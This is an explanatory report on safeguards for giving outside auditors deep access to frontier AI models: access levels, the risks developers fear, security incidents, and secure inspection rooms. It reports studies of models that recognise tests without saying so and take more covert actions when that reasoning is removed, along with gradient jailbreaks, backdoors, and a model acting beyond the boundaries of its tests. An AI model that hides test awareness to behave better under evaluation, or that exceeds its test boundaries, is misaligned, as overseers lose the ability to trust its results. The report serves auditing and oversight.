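# Safeguards for giving outside auditors deep access to frontier AI models

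## What deep access is and why auditors ask for it

In AI auditing, deep access means access to a model's internal workings, to unpublished information about how its developer built and tested it, or to both. The developer is the company that trains and controls the model. An auditor is any outside person or organisation that examines the model or the company's practices, including the many organisations that call themselves evaluators. Auditors look for dangerous abilities, such as skill at writing attack software, and for unwanted tendencies, such as deceiving users. They can do much of this through the kind of interface customers use, but some tests need deeper access, which developers restrict to protect trade secrets and security. Safeguards meant to give auditors this access while protecting developers include secure rooms, vetted staff, logs, time limits and duties of confidentiality.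 How much a safeguard limits an audit depends on why the auditor needed the access.

### Inside a model and around it

A large language model is a network that turns text into numbers, transforms the numbers in many layers, and turns the result back into text. Its weights are the learned numbers that govern those transformations, and anyone who copies them has the model. Activations are the intermediate values the network computes for a particular input, so they change with every prompt while the weights stay fixed. A gradient measures how much a chosen result, such as the probability of a given answer, would shift with a small change to each weight or input value. Developers use gradients to train models, and auditors can use them to search for inputs that make a model fail. Many models also output a chain of thought, which is reasoning text that comes before the answer and that developers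 do not always show.

Black-box access lets an auditor send inputs to a model and read its outputs, sometimes including the chain of thought. This is enough to send several hundred harmful requests and count the refusals. Grey-box access adds partial access to the internals through the probabilities behind each output word, some activations, or limited fine-tuning (further training on examples the auditor picks). An auditor can use the probabilities to estimate how likely a rare dangerous answer is without drawing thousands of samples to find one.

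White-box access lets an auditor run any analysis on a model's internals. One example is a gradient-based attack, in which software repeatedly finds and makes the small changes to a prompt that most raise the probability of a forbidden answer. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish, and a human tester would be unlikely to find them. Deep access also includes outside-the-box information, which is unpublished facts about training, data, internal tests and safeguards. An auditor who has the training data can search it for things the developer missed. Researchers who searched widely used public datasets this way found child-abuse material in them.

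This vocabulary comes largely from Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, who borrowed the three "box" terms from software testing and added "outside-the-box" themselves. They also distinguished between being able to analyse the weights in any way and being able to take them away, which the term "white-box" tends to conflate. An auditor who can do the first but not the second has what they call "de facto" white-box access. They list ten kinds of test that an auditor can run on a model itself. Black-box access permits four of them and de facto white-box access permits all ten, so holding a copy of the weights doesn't make any more of them possible.

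Most of the safeguards for deep access rely on the fact that auditors do not need the weights on their own machines. If they did, a developer would have to trust them as it trusts itself. Instead, the developer can keep the weights on its own servers and let auditors run their analyses there, or have auditors work in a room from which no equipment leaves. However, Casper and colleagues point out that a small subset of the weights could probably be taken off-site without much danger, while certain values computed from the weights and activations might allow someone to reconstruct the parameters. A rule that only forbids removing weights is therefore both too strict and too loose, and someone has to judge what each requested output would reveal.

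### The case for depth in 2024

Casper and colleagues argue that a language model accepts more possible inputs than anyone could try, so a finite set of queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out. Their example is sycophancy, the tendency to pander to a user's views. An auditor might want to know whether a model answers differently once a user has revealed that they are conservative or liberal. With black-box access, the auditor can compare answers and report no sign of pandering. White-box access also lets the auditor train a classifier to guess the user's politics from the model's activations. If no classifier can do this, the model lacks the information it would need to pander, which is much stronger evidence that it doesn't.

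A successful classifier shows that the model registers the user's politics, but not whether the model acts on them. One would expect a capable model to register a great deal. Casper and colleagues call such methods imperfect and still under research.

The evidence on attacks and fine-tuning was firmer. Several of the most effective attacks then known against the closed models GPT-4 and Claude 2 began as white-box attacks on open models. Black-box auditors can transfer attacks in the same way, but only to the extent that the open model resembles the closed one. Fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples could almost entirely undo the safety training of some models. An auditor who can only send prompts may therefore learn how well a developer has hidden an ability, but little about whether it has been removed. That matters most where the weights might leak or customers can fine-tune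 the model.

### Models that recognise tests

A newer argument for deep access is based on evaluation awareness, or test awareness, which is a model's capacity to tell a test from real use and to behave differently in the two. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a clean result is weak evidence of how it will behave afterwards. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (May 2026) gives this as the main reason for white-box access. Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, wrote the piece with AVERI, an organisation that promotes AI auditing.

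Apollo Research reports an experiment it ran with OpenAI on o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. They edited the model's chain of thought and measured how often it then took covert actions. When they removed reasoning about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Because removing and inserting the reasoning had opposite effects, the results are less likely to be an accident of the editing. The experiment required only the ability to read and rewrite the reasoning text, so it is a good argument for giving auditors more than ordinary black-box access, but a weaker one for giving them access to the model's activations.

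The case for giving auditors access to activations depends on evidence that a model can recognize a test without saying so in its text. Anthropic looked for such evidence in the 2026 system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The company ran automated audits that put the model through staged scenarios, and discarded those that mentioned testing outright. A tool called an activation verbalizer turned the model's activations just before each reply into a short English description, and a grader checked the descriptions for signs that the model was treating the scenario as a test. Of the model's turns, 83.0% showed no such sign, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed some form of awareness. The card's text says only that most of this last group was unspoken. An online summary, *Evaluation Awareness*, reads the split from the card's chart as 6.5% unspoken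 only, 0.8% spoken only and 0.3% both. Apollo quotes the first two of these three figures.

So an auditor who read all the output would have missed most of the test recognition that Anthropic's tool detected. The tool flagged only seven of roughly 2,700 turns in 465 transcripts from internal use of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, so it was not flagging turns indiscriminately. However, a second detection method was noisy and agreed only weakly with the first.

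It is much less clear how the unspoken recognition affected the model's behaviour. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in alignment scores between the scenarios that provoked a lot of it and the rest. It also tried steering, which means adding or subtracting a pattern in the activations while the model runs. In an early version of the model, suppressing the patterns associated with test awareness moderately increased misbehaviour, mostly by making the model more willing to cooperate with human misuse. Deception, power-seeking and self-preservation hardly changed. Apollo's argument is about those three behaviours, so the experiment supports it less than the headline percentages suggest.

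Auditors still have reason to worry about relying on what a model writes, because models can recognize a test without saying so. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body, compared Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 with its successor, Opus 4.6. When asked afterward, Opus 4.6 identified test settings 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. But the rate of unprompted remarks about being tested fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that a later model, Mythos 5, still showed significant rates of test awareness, which it did not always state.

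Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, cite the UK AISI figures and test whether current tools can detect when a model recognises a test without saying so. They trained an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, to print a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and to keep any mention of tests out of its reasoning. The sign showed them which prompts the model had recognised as tests. They then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations, but none of their methods did so reliably. They tried ten linear probes (simple classifiers), 22 readouts from a technique that translates activations into vocabulary, and a model trained to answer questions about activations.

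That result is a problem for anyone who wants white-box access as a cure for test awareness, but it has limits. In one prompt setting, the sign appeared on 99.7% of questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, and on only 5.0% of items from HarmBench, a set of harmful requests. Donnelly and colleagues thus mostly captured the recognition of exam questions, while a safety auditor cares more about whether a model recognises safety tests. They also note a study of open-weight reasoning models in which adding or removing statements about being tested changed the answers slightly at most. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) does link internals to speech, finding that steering activations towards the test-like side made open models mention tests more often, by amounts that varied with the model.

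Together, the studies suggest that auditors need access to a model's activations to look directly for unspoken recognition, but that even auditors who have this access and find none cannot yet rule it out.

### The case for black-box access as the minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) ask what minimum access an auditor needs. They compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's "skeleton" (its design without the weights) and the trained model. The same data and procedure can produce models that behave quite differently, so an auditor who has only those cannot tell how the trained model will behave. The auditor therefore needs access to the trained model, and querying it is the least intrusive way to examine it.

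Cen and Alur see several advantages in limiting auditors to black-box access unless there is a reason to go further. Queries reveal little of the company's technology, are cheap to repeat, and can test situations that have not yet arisen. One standard test can also be used on many systems and still works if their design changes. Cen and Alur compare black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to inspecting every component. Deeper access brings the auditor closer to being able to rebuild the system, which could undermine the company's competitive position or help an attacker. They regard the training procedure as arguably the most valuable secret, so outside-the-box information can be as sensitive as anything inside the model.

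One of their reasons is now less convincing. They observe that human recruiters can misreport their preferences when an auditor is watching, whereas black-box results are "guaranteed to be faithful" to how an AI system would behave in practice. This is reasonable for software that scores job applicants, which is the subject of the New York City law they use as a case study. But when a model can tell a test from real use, whether it behaves the same way in both is the point in dispute.

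The rest of Cen and Alur's argument stands, and it leaves room for deeper access. They say that black-box access is not always sufficient, since it cannot show what a developer intended or whether the developer followed good practice. To decide how much access an audit needs, they propose treating it as a statistical hypothesis test. The parties first agree on a presumption, for instance that the system complies with a rule, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. They then agree on the error rate they will tolerate. The auditor needs enough access to gather evidence that could overturn the presumption at that error rate. This gives the parties a standard for judging requests for access, but someone still has to choose the presumption, and for a model that might conceal its behaviour, that choice largely determines how much access the auditor needs.

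### Levels of access, levels of assurance

If the right depth of access varies from case to case, developers and auditors need a way to specify it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three access levels that combine access to the model, unpublished information and time. The paper ties these levels to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. The Code does not define "appropriate" but refers to three standards: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods.

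| Level | Model access | Unpublished information | Time | Proposed standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with chain of thought, versions without safety training, and filters the auditor can switch off | Minimal, such as the system prompt and the company's assertions about its own tests | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Grey-box: adds fine-tuning, output probabilities and control over how the model picks its words | Substantial, such as the methods behind internal tests | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
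| AL3 | White-box: adds full activations and gradients, and fine-tuning towards any objective the auditor sets | Comprehensive, such as a breakdown of the training data and full internal test reports | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

Charnock and colleagues placed AL2 at the state of the art because companies had at some point offered each of its main forms of model access. They placed AL3 beyond the state of the art because, as far as they knew, no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. They say they relied on public information about current access and that the Code allows interpretations other than theirs.

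Apollo Research wants the minimum package for outside evaluators to include activations, and suggests that EU guidelines specify what counts as state-of-the-art access. Including activations would move a central part of AL3 into AL2. This matters in practice because a test for unspoken awareness like Anthropic's needs activations, which the AL2 package does not include.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) grade how much confidence an audit's conclusion deserves. Their AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover the whole company as well as its models, and the upper levels are designed to rule out deliberate deception by the developer.

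| Level | Duration | Typical access | What it can still miss | Feasible, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box, chain of thought, some internal documents | Abilities that are hard to elicit; any intentional concealment | Already |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box, safety documents, records of computing use, staff interviews | Undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
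| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box for all models, authority to examine anything | Very sophisticated deception; compromised hardware | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Adds tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Entirely new evasion techniques | Possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assume that significant investment begins soon. Brundage and colleagues estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost between $300,000 and $600,000, and that audits at the top level would cost several million dollars a year, but they call these estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Therefore, even these advocates of deep access do not generally ask for full white-box access today.

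The two scales are similar enough to be confused, but their labels do not quite match. Brundage and colleagues count logits, the raw scores behind a model's choice of each word, as part of the black-box access at AAL-1, while Charnock and colleagues class them as grey-box. Readers could therefore misread an audit report that names only a level and does not list what the auditor could do.

The work favouring deep access also comes from a fairly small group of people. Stephen Casper, lead author of the 2024 paper, co-authored both 2026 papers, and staff of Apollo and of METR, another evaluation organisation, contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Evaluators also stand to gain from better access. That is no reason to dismiss their arguments, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent researchers would be.

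### What auditors have actually received

Practice has lagged well behind these proposals. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access of ordinary users, through black-box interfaces, and a few had early or privileged access. A small but growing number of collaborations with government institutes had tested deeper access, such as to the chain of thought or internal documentation, but grey-box and white-box access remained "highly limited". Confidential contracts, drawn up case by case, usually set the terms of access.

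Developers that gave auditors access tended to share documents and safeguards before model internals. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic gave UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), several versions of their safety filters, along with filter scores, details of the safeguards' design and lists of known vulnerabilities. METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and Brundage and colleagues count that review among the first AAL-1 audits.

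In May 2026, according to Apollo Research, outside evaluators could still use a model's chain of thought only when the developer chose to provide it. Meanwhile, Anthropic was internally steering its own models to reduce their awareness of being tested. Apollo asked for outside evaluators to get an interface that lets them do the same. It also asked for a general rule that external evaluators get the functional equivalent of whatever access a company's internal tests relied on, unless the company can show that they don't need it.

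## What developers fear losing, and whether safeguards answer the fear

A developer may agree that an audit needs deep access and still refuse to grant it for fear of what the company could lose. Someone could copy the weights, learn the company's methods, misuse a version of the model that never refuses, or reveal weak points in the model's safeguards. The audit could also embarrass the company or expose it to lawsuits. A safeguard against one of these losses may not prevent another.

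### Five kinds of loss

Theft of the model's weights is probably the hardest loss to undo. A thief can remove the model's refusals and run it without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot withdraw the copy. If the model has dangerous abilities, the theft endangers the public as well as the company.

Leaked methods would help a rival build a comparable model. These methods include how the company chose its training data, which techniques worked, and which expensive experiments failed. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names information about computing power and training as commercially sensitive, and gives this as one reason the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Methods can leave a company in documents or as tacit knowledge, the know-how a person carries in memory. Charnock and colleagues warn that auditors who review several developers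 could unintentionally pass such knowledge between them. Even limited access carries some of this risk, since researchers have inferred details of closed models' designs from the models' outputs.

Misuse is a danger because auditors often need a "helpful-only" version of the model, which doesn't refuse harmful requests, to find out what the model can do. Charnock and colleagues imagine a malicious evaluator who uses such a model for help with a cyberattack. The evaluator would need only the model's answers, and so would a thief with an honest auditor's stolen login.

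A good audit of a developer's safety filters may produce a list of ways around them, which would help attackers until the developer fixes the problems. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI companies, therefore advises developers to weigh completeness against security when they document their safeguards for auditors.

Embarrassment and liability differ from the other losses because they can follow from an audit that went well. Charnock and colleagues count reputational damage among the risks of wider access, since concerning behaviour by a model might become public. A written finding could also help someone who later sues the company. But the public may benefit from knowing about a real danger, so keeping every bad finding secret would defeat much of the purpose of an outside audit. Developers have better grounds to complain about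 incorrect findings. Deeper access should make those rarer, because auditors with more time and information can repeat their tests and are less likely to overstate a risk.

### The RUSI taskforce's map of the risks

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) sets out which kinds of access create which security risks. It reports the work of a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. Through three online workshops between October and December 2025 and individual consultations, the taskforce involved 39 experts, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and staff of AI companies. Google supported the project. The paper considers only access to closed models by evaluation companies and independent researchers, so its ratings don't cover access by government regulators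 or law enforcement.

The taskforce distinguishes seven categories of risk:

- Model theft: an adversary copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers, which is known as distillation.
- Capability reconstruction: an adversary learns enough about the training process to build a similar model.
- Model manipulation: an adversary alters the model itself, for instance by removing safety controls or planting a backdoor (a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour).
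- Jailbreak or safety bypass: an adversary gets an unaltered model to ignore its safety controls.
- Accidental exposure: sensitive information gets out through a mistake.
- Credential compromise: an attacker obtains an auditor's passwords or keys.
- Access persistence: an auditor's access stays open after the agreed period, and someone exploits it.

The paper adds "weaponisation", the use of a model's abilities to do real harm, as a possible result of the other risks. It has no category for embarrassment or liability.

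The access-risk matrix then rates how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. "High" means that the access is a primary mechanism for the threat, and that an attack would be much harder without it. "Medium" means that it meaningfully helps, and "low" that it contributes little or indirectly. These are the ratings for six kinds of access, with a dash where the matrix gives none:

| Kind of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Model manipulation | Safety bypass | Accidental exposure | Credential compromise | Access persistence |
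|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

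The ratings do not measure how likely an attack is or how much damage it would do, so two "high" ratings can stand for very different losses. For example, querying is rated high for safety bypass, but every paying customer can query a released model, and developers already accept that risk. Reading internals is rated high for theft, which would be a much more serious loss.

That rating for theft also depends on how the developer arranges the access. The matrix puts reading activations and reading weights in one row and lists theft of the weights as the main danger there. De facto white-box access largely avoids that danger because the auditor never gets a copy of the weights. The ratings are best read as the risk before safeguards reduce it.

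Hurel and colleagues conclude that changing a model's internals carries the highest risk overall, while queries and evaluation results carry the lowest. They also list technical, procedural and contractual controls by risk, but the list has no entry for model manipulation, the main danger of changing a model's internals. The nearest control is "sandboxed fine-tuning", which they list under jailbreaks. A developer can give auditors a separate copy of the model to alter, then delete that copy, so that their changes don't reach customers. The developer still has to guard the altered copy against misuse, because it may no longer refuse harmful requests.

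Hurel and colleagues call their ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical. They based the ratings on research, public incidents and the opinions of experts they consulted, and they ask for data from real evaluations to check the ratings against.

### Incidents among auditors and contractors

Most of Hurel and colleagues' examples did not involve auditors. For model theft, they cite OpenAI's statement that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have trained its own models on answers from OpenAI's models, which it would have collected through the ordinary interface. For model manipulation, they cite WormGPT, a tool for criminals whose creator fine-tuned an open model. These cases show that the harms are real, but not how much auditors' access would add to them.

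In the closest case, Meta distributed a model called LLaMA to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues classify this as accidental exposure and attribute it to human and technical errors along with poor protection. The case is a good argument against sending weights to outsiders, but it is less relevant to auditors who work on the developer's servers and never hold a copy.

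In August 2026, METR (2026) published an account of two attacks on its own systems. In March, a METR researcher was running AI agents through an app on a personal cloud server. The app was meant to require a Google login, but a bug switched the login off and left the app open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and asked one of the agents for the key it used to reach a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume credits worth about $600,000 that the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations often use models heavily and the key had no spending limit.

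The stolen key gave access only to models that were already public, and the researcher had no access to confidential material. METR also holds keys to unreleased models and to models without their usual safeguards, and it keeps those keys behind stricter barriers. The theft of one of them would have been far more serious for the developer.

The second attack, in May 2026, came closer to confidential data. After a tip-off, METR saw attackers probing its public systems, using AI agents to look for weaknesses, and trying to trick its staff into revealing passwords. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. Around the same time, a flaw in METR's public website for viewing test transcripts allowed access to a database of unpublished results, which mistakenly included data from sensitive models. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw.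 The attackers had probed that part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken anything.

METR believes that neither attack reached sensitive information. This is its own account, but an outside security firm checked the findings on the March theft, and METR showed the text to several AI companies before publishing it. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public services from its internal ones, and begun to monitor keys for unusual use. The sensitive data listed in its account includes unpublished test results, hidden chains of thought, and information about architectures, training and release dates, but no model weights. A developer that gives METR access therefore needs to worry mainly about what METR keeps on its own systems, which is a reason to have auditors do more of their work on the developer's systems.

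A more worrying case involves Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, released only to selected users. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group from a private online forum had gained access to it on the day Anthropic announced the release. According to SiliconANGLE (2026), which relayed the report, the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluated models for Anthropic. Fortune (2026) adds that the members guessed where to find the model from what an earlier leak had revealed about Anthropic's practices. The group reportedly kept using the model, though not for cyberattacks. Bloomberg's source supported the story with screenshots and a live demonstration. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication of activity beyond the contractor's systems, but its statement did not confirm the access.

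If the report is accurate, the incident combined compromised credentials with misuse by an insider, and nobody needed to copy any weights. Vetting the contractor's staff or accepting logins only from approved devices might have helped, but a rule against exporting weights would have made no difference.

The models themselves can also cause problems. In August 2026, OpenAI (2026) said that two outside testing partners had reported model activity beyond the intended boundaries of their cybersecurity tests.

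### The argument for accepting deep access

Charnock and colleagues argue that developers can probably reduce the risks of outside access with safeguards from other industries, and that the benefits might therefore outweigh the problems. With a comparison to employees added, the argument has three premises:

1. Developers withhold deep access because they fear leaks.
2. Safeguards can reduce the risk of leaks to the level that developers already accept from their employees.
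3. The benefits of deep access exceed the remaining risk and the cost.

If all three are true, developers should find deep access acceptable. Each of them is partly right.

### Reasons other than leaks

The industry cites leaks as one reason for caution. The Frontier Model Forum says that auditors should get only the information they need, and that developers should protect intellectual property such as training data and weights. It also wants auditors to show that they can handle privileged access before they receive it, which seems fair given METR's experience.

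But the Forum also gives reasons that have little to do with leaks. It says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and that the quality of their methods varies. Without technical standards, different auditors' results are hard to compare. Repeating a developer's tests also takes a lot of time and computing power. The Forum does not list fear of bad findings, but an industry body would be unlikely to do so.

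A company's attitude to scrutiny, as well as its fear of leaks, may affect how much access it gives. Hurel and colleagues cite research that found some major companies were fairly open, while others gave outsiders almost no access to non-public models. If fear of leaks alone explained these decisions, companies with similar secrets should offer similar access. This is weak evidence, because the companies may judge the same danger differently.

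Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a developer wants control over publication to protect trade secrets or to hide embarrassing results, since the same control allows both. In October 2026, Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets. The terms Anthropic later announced for METR fit that explanation better, because they allow narrow redactions but no veto over findings about risk.

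Cost and delay are a more ordinary obstacle. Someone at the company has to prepare the documents, set up the access, answer the auditor's questions and supervise the work. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack staff with experience of the necessary safeguards, and that experienced staff may not have time. They also say that longer evaluations could interfere with release dates. Safeguards can add to the cost and delay, since a more secure arrangement usually takes more work to set up and run. Charnock and colleagues suggest common standards to shorten negotiations, and a single member of staff to coordinate each evaluation. Both would save work, but neither would help a company that is about to release its model.

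Fear of leaks is probably one serious obstacle to deep access among several, so a company with perfect safeguards might still prefer not to be audited deeply.

### Auditors compared with employees

Developers already trust many of their own staff with valuable secrets, and that trust is sometimes misplaced. Hurel and colleagues cite a former Google engineer whom US prosecutors charged with stealing trade secrets about the hardware and software of the company's AI supercomputing centres. Auditors therefore have to meet a standard well short of perfect security.

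Employees have reasons for loyalty that auditors lack. They depend on the company for their salary and career, and many hold equity that could lose value if a rival obtained the company's secrets. Auditors with the same ties would lose their independence and be less credible. Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they are evaluating.

However, AI companies regularly hire each other's staff, who bring their knowledge with them. Anthropic's own founders came from OpenAI. Most auditors do not go on to train models for a competitor, so in this respect they may pose less risk than employees. But an auditor may examine a competitor's model the following month, and some auditors eventually join developers. Rules on conflicting work and later employment can reduce this risk.

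An evaluation organisation that leaked one developer's secrets would probably lose access to every developer's models, and therefore much of its work. This risk should make the organisation strict with its staff, although it is a weaker deterrent for an employee who is about to leave.

Auditors should be compared with employees who do similar work, since companies do not show everything to all their staff either. Reuters reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space, and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Working on company hardware should remove much of the difference in security between auditors and employees, because the company can protect and monitor the auditors' machines like its own. Even under this arrangement, Anthropic considers customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture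 too sensitive to share.

Whether safeguards can match the employee standard depends on the type of loss. They can probably exceed it for copied weights, making an auditor less able to steal a model than an engineer who works on it every day. Some employees need to move, store or modify the weights, but an auditor can work through a secure room or a controlled remote interface that never releases them. Hurel and colleagues recommend environments that block exports, hardware that protects data during processing, and a review of each session's log.

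Safeguards are much weaker against leaked methods. The recommended controls include separating information into compartments, showing auditors only what they need, and forbidding them by contract to use it competitively, but auditors will still remember any clever training technique they learn. So will employees, who usually know far more and may well join a rival. The premise could hold for methods too, mainly because developers already tolerate this high risk from their staff. It is least convincing for an auditor who examines several competitors at once.

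Outside auditors and employees are more alike in the risk that they will misuse a model without refusals. Employees who test for dangerous abilities also need such a model, and expiring logins, approved devices and records of what people ask can restrict both groups. The Mythos report suggests that contractors' accounts are especially weak, since the developer has less control over who uses them. The fear that auditors will reveal weak points in safeguards is easier to address, because the parties can agree that auditors will tell the developer first and publish details only after it has fixed the problem. Cybersecurity researchers have long used this procedure.

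There is little evidence on how well these safeguards work for AI auditors. Hurel and colleagues want companies and evaluators to collect data on how effective controls are, and Charnock and colleagues say only that safeguards can "likely" mitigate the risks. They add that some tools for analysing a model privately must become more efficient before they can reliably handle very large computations.

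Even if auditors were as trustworthy as employees, they would add to the total risk. A developer accepts the risk from an engineer because it needs the engineer's work. That doesn't mean it should accept the same risk from someone whose work it values less. Six more people with company laptops would add little risk at a large company, but a dozen evaluation organisations, each with its own network, would give attackers many more places to attack.

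### Who benefits and who pays

Charnock and colleagues support their claim about benefits by noting that companies often arrange outside assessments that no law requires. Companies presumably think these assessments are worth the trouble. But most of them have been black-box and often lasted only days, so they are little evidence of whether companies would find deep ones worthwhile.

A developer does gain something from deeper access, since auditors might find faults that the developer's staff missed, and customers and governments may trust the results more. But much of the benefit goes to other people. If an audit prevents a dangerous release, the public is safer, while the company has paid for the audit and lost the revenue from the release. Deep access could easily be good for society but bad for the developer. If so, there would be a stronger case for requiring access by law, or compensating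 developers for the costs, than for asking them to volunteer.

The public also has something to lose, because a stolen model with dangerous abilities could harm many people. Auditors have the most to find in the most dangerous models, which is a reason to give them the deepest access there. But a leak of such a model's weights, or of ways around its safeguards, would also do the most damage. Nobody has published good estimates of the benefit or the harm, so the case for access is strongest where it hardly changes the chance of a leak, as when auditors analyse a model that stays on the developer's servers.

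On this reasoning, developers should be more willing to let auditors study activations under controlled conditions than to disclose how they trained the model. Yet they have tended to share documents first, probably for two reasons. A company can select and edit a document in an afternoon, while safe access to activations requires engineering work. Documents also let the developer decide what the auditor sees.

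Information that is both a trade secret and evidence of risk is the hardest to handle. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that companies may regard information as crucial intellectual property even though it is relevant to assessing a model's risks, and that this has led to disputes and redactions. For instance, the training method that gives a company its lead might also have taught its model to hide its reasoning. An auditor would have to learn about the method to assess the risk, and would still know about it after leaving a secure room.

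## Secure rooms and controlled remote access

A secure room is a controlled place, usually on the developer's premises, where auditors work on equipment they cannot take away. Auditors can also work from their own offices through a controlled remote interface, which runs their analyses on the developer's servers without releasing the weights. A third option is a secure enclave, hardware that isolates a computation even from the machine's owner and proves which code ran. Developers can combine these arrangements, and auditors can prepare for any of them by writing their tests on a mock model that contains no secrets.

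### A visit to a secure room

An auditor who wants to find out whether a model recognises tests without mentioning them needs access to its activations. The following example of a visit for this purpose borrows most of its rules from court-ordered software inspections.

The auditor shows identification at the entrance, signs a log and leaves their phone, laptop, watch and memory sticks in a locker. The room contains the developer's workstation, which has no internet connection and no working ports for storage devices, but has a private link to the servers that hold the model. The workstation could not run a large model by itself. A model with a trillion one-byte weights takes up 1 terabyte, and an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding the weights alone would take at least 13 of these chips.

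The approved tools on the workstation include a programming language, a statistics package and a program for recording activations. The auditor has also written a script for this test, and the developer's security staff checked the script a few days earlier. The auditor runs several thousand prompts, records the activations and trains a classifier to tell the test prompts from ordinary ones. The recordings stay on the developer's disks.

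Before leaving, the auditor puts a table of accuracy scores, a graph and two pages of notes in an export folder. A member of the developer's staff then carries out an export review, checking each item for secrets and either releasing it, asking for changes or refusing to release it. The auditor collects their phone and leaves, and receives the approved files later.

These rules make the audit much harder. The auditor can't look up an error message online or show a puzzling graph to a colleague, and may lose a day by forgetting a file. Export review also lets the developer see the findings before the rest of the auditor's team does, and a reviewer who wanted to suppress an awkward result could call it a trade secret. The parties can reduce this risk by agreeing in advance on the grounds for refusal and by choosing a reviewer who did not work on the model. The auditor should also be free to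 report that the developer withheld something.

### What an export quota can stop

A developer can limit how much data auditors export, as well as what it contains. Suppose auditors may export 100 megabytes (MB) a day and the model is the 1 TB one above. Copying its weights would take 10,000 days, or about 27 years. Compressing each weight to half a byte would shorten that to about 14 years, still far longer than any audit.

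The same quota allows very few raw activations to be taken out. A model of this size might represent each token (a word or piece of a word) as a list of 16,384 numbers in every layer, called an activation vector. At two bytes per number, each vector takes up about 33 kilobytes, so 100 MB holds about 3,050 of them. If the model has 100 layers, that is enough for about 30 tokens, or a sentence or two. An auditor who wants to compare thousands of prompts therefore has to do the analysis inside and take out only summaries. For example, a classifier's accuracy in each of the 100 layers fits in 400 bytes.

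However, a quota is much less effective against other losses. English text takes up roughly four bytes per token, so 100 MB a day is about 25 million tokens of the model's answers, which could help a rival train an imitation. A safety filter with a billion one-byte weights could be exported in full in ten days. A training secret can fit in one sentence, which an auditor can remember without exporting anything. A sensible developer would set separate limits for different kinds of data, with a low limit for numbers that come directly from the weights, and have a person check any text.

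### Inspection rooms in American lawsuits

Lawyers and their experts have worked in rooms like this for years. In American patent cases, a company often has to show its source code to a competitor's lawyers, under a protective order that limits what they may do with it. The federal court for the Northern District of California, which covers much of Silicon Valley, publishes a model order for such cases. Under this order, the owner provides the code in searchable form on a secured, offline computer in a secured room. The visitors may not copy any of it to a device. They can request paper copies of limited portions that they reasonably need for court filings, expert reports or trial, but not just to read the code elsewhere. If the owner objects to the amount, the parties can take the dispute to the judge.

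In September 2024, authors who were suing OpenAI in California for copyright infringement agreed with the company on similar rules for inspecting its training data. Their representatives could examine the data on an offline computer at OpenAI's San Francisco office after showing identification and signing a visitors' log and a confidentiality agreement. They could not bring in phones, cameras or computers. They could take notes but not copy training data into them.

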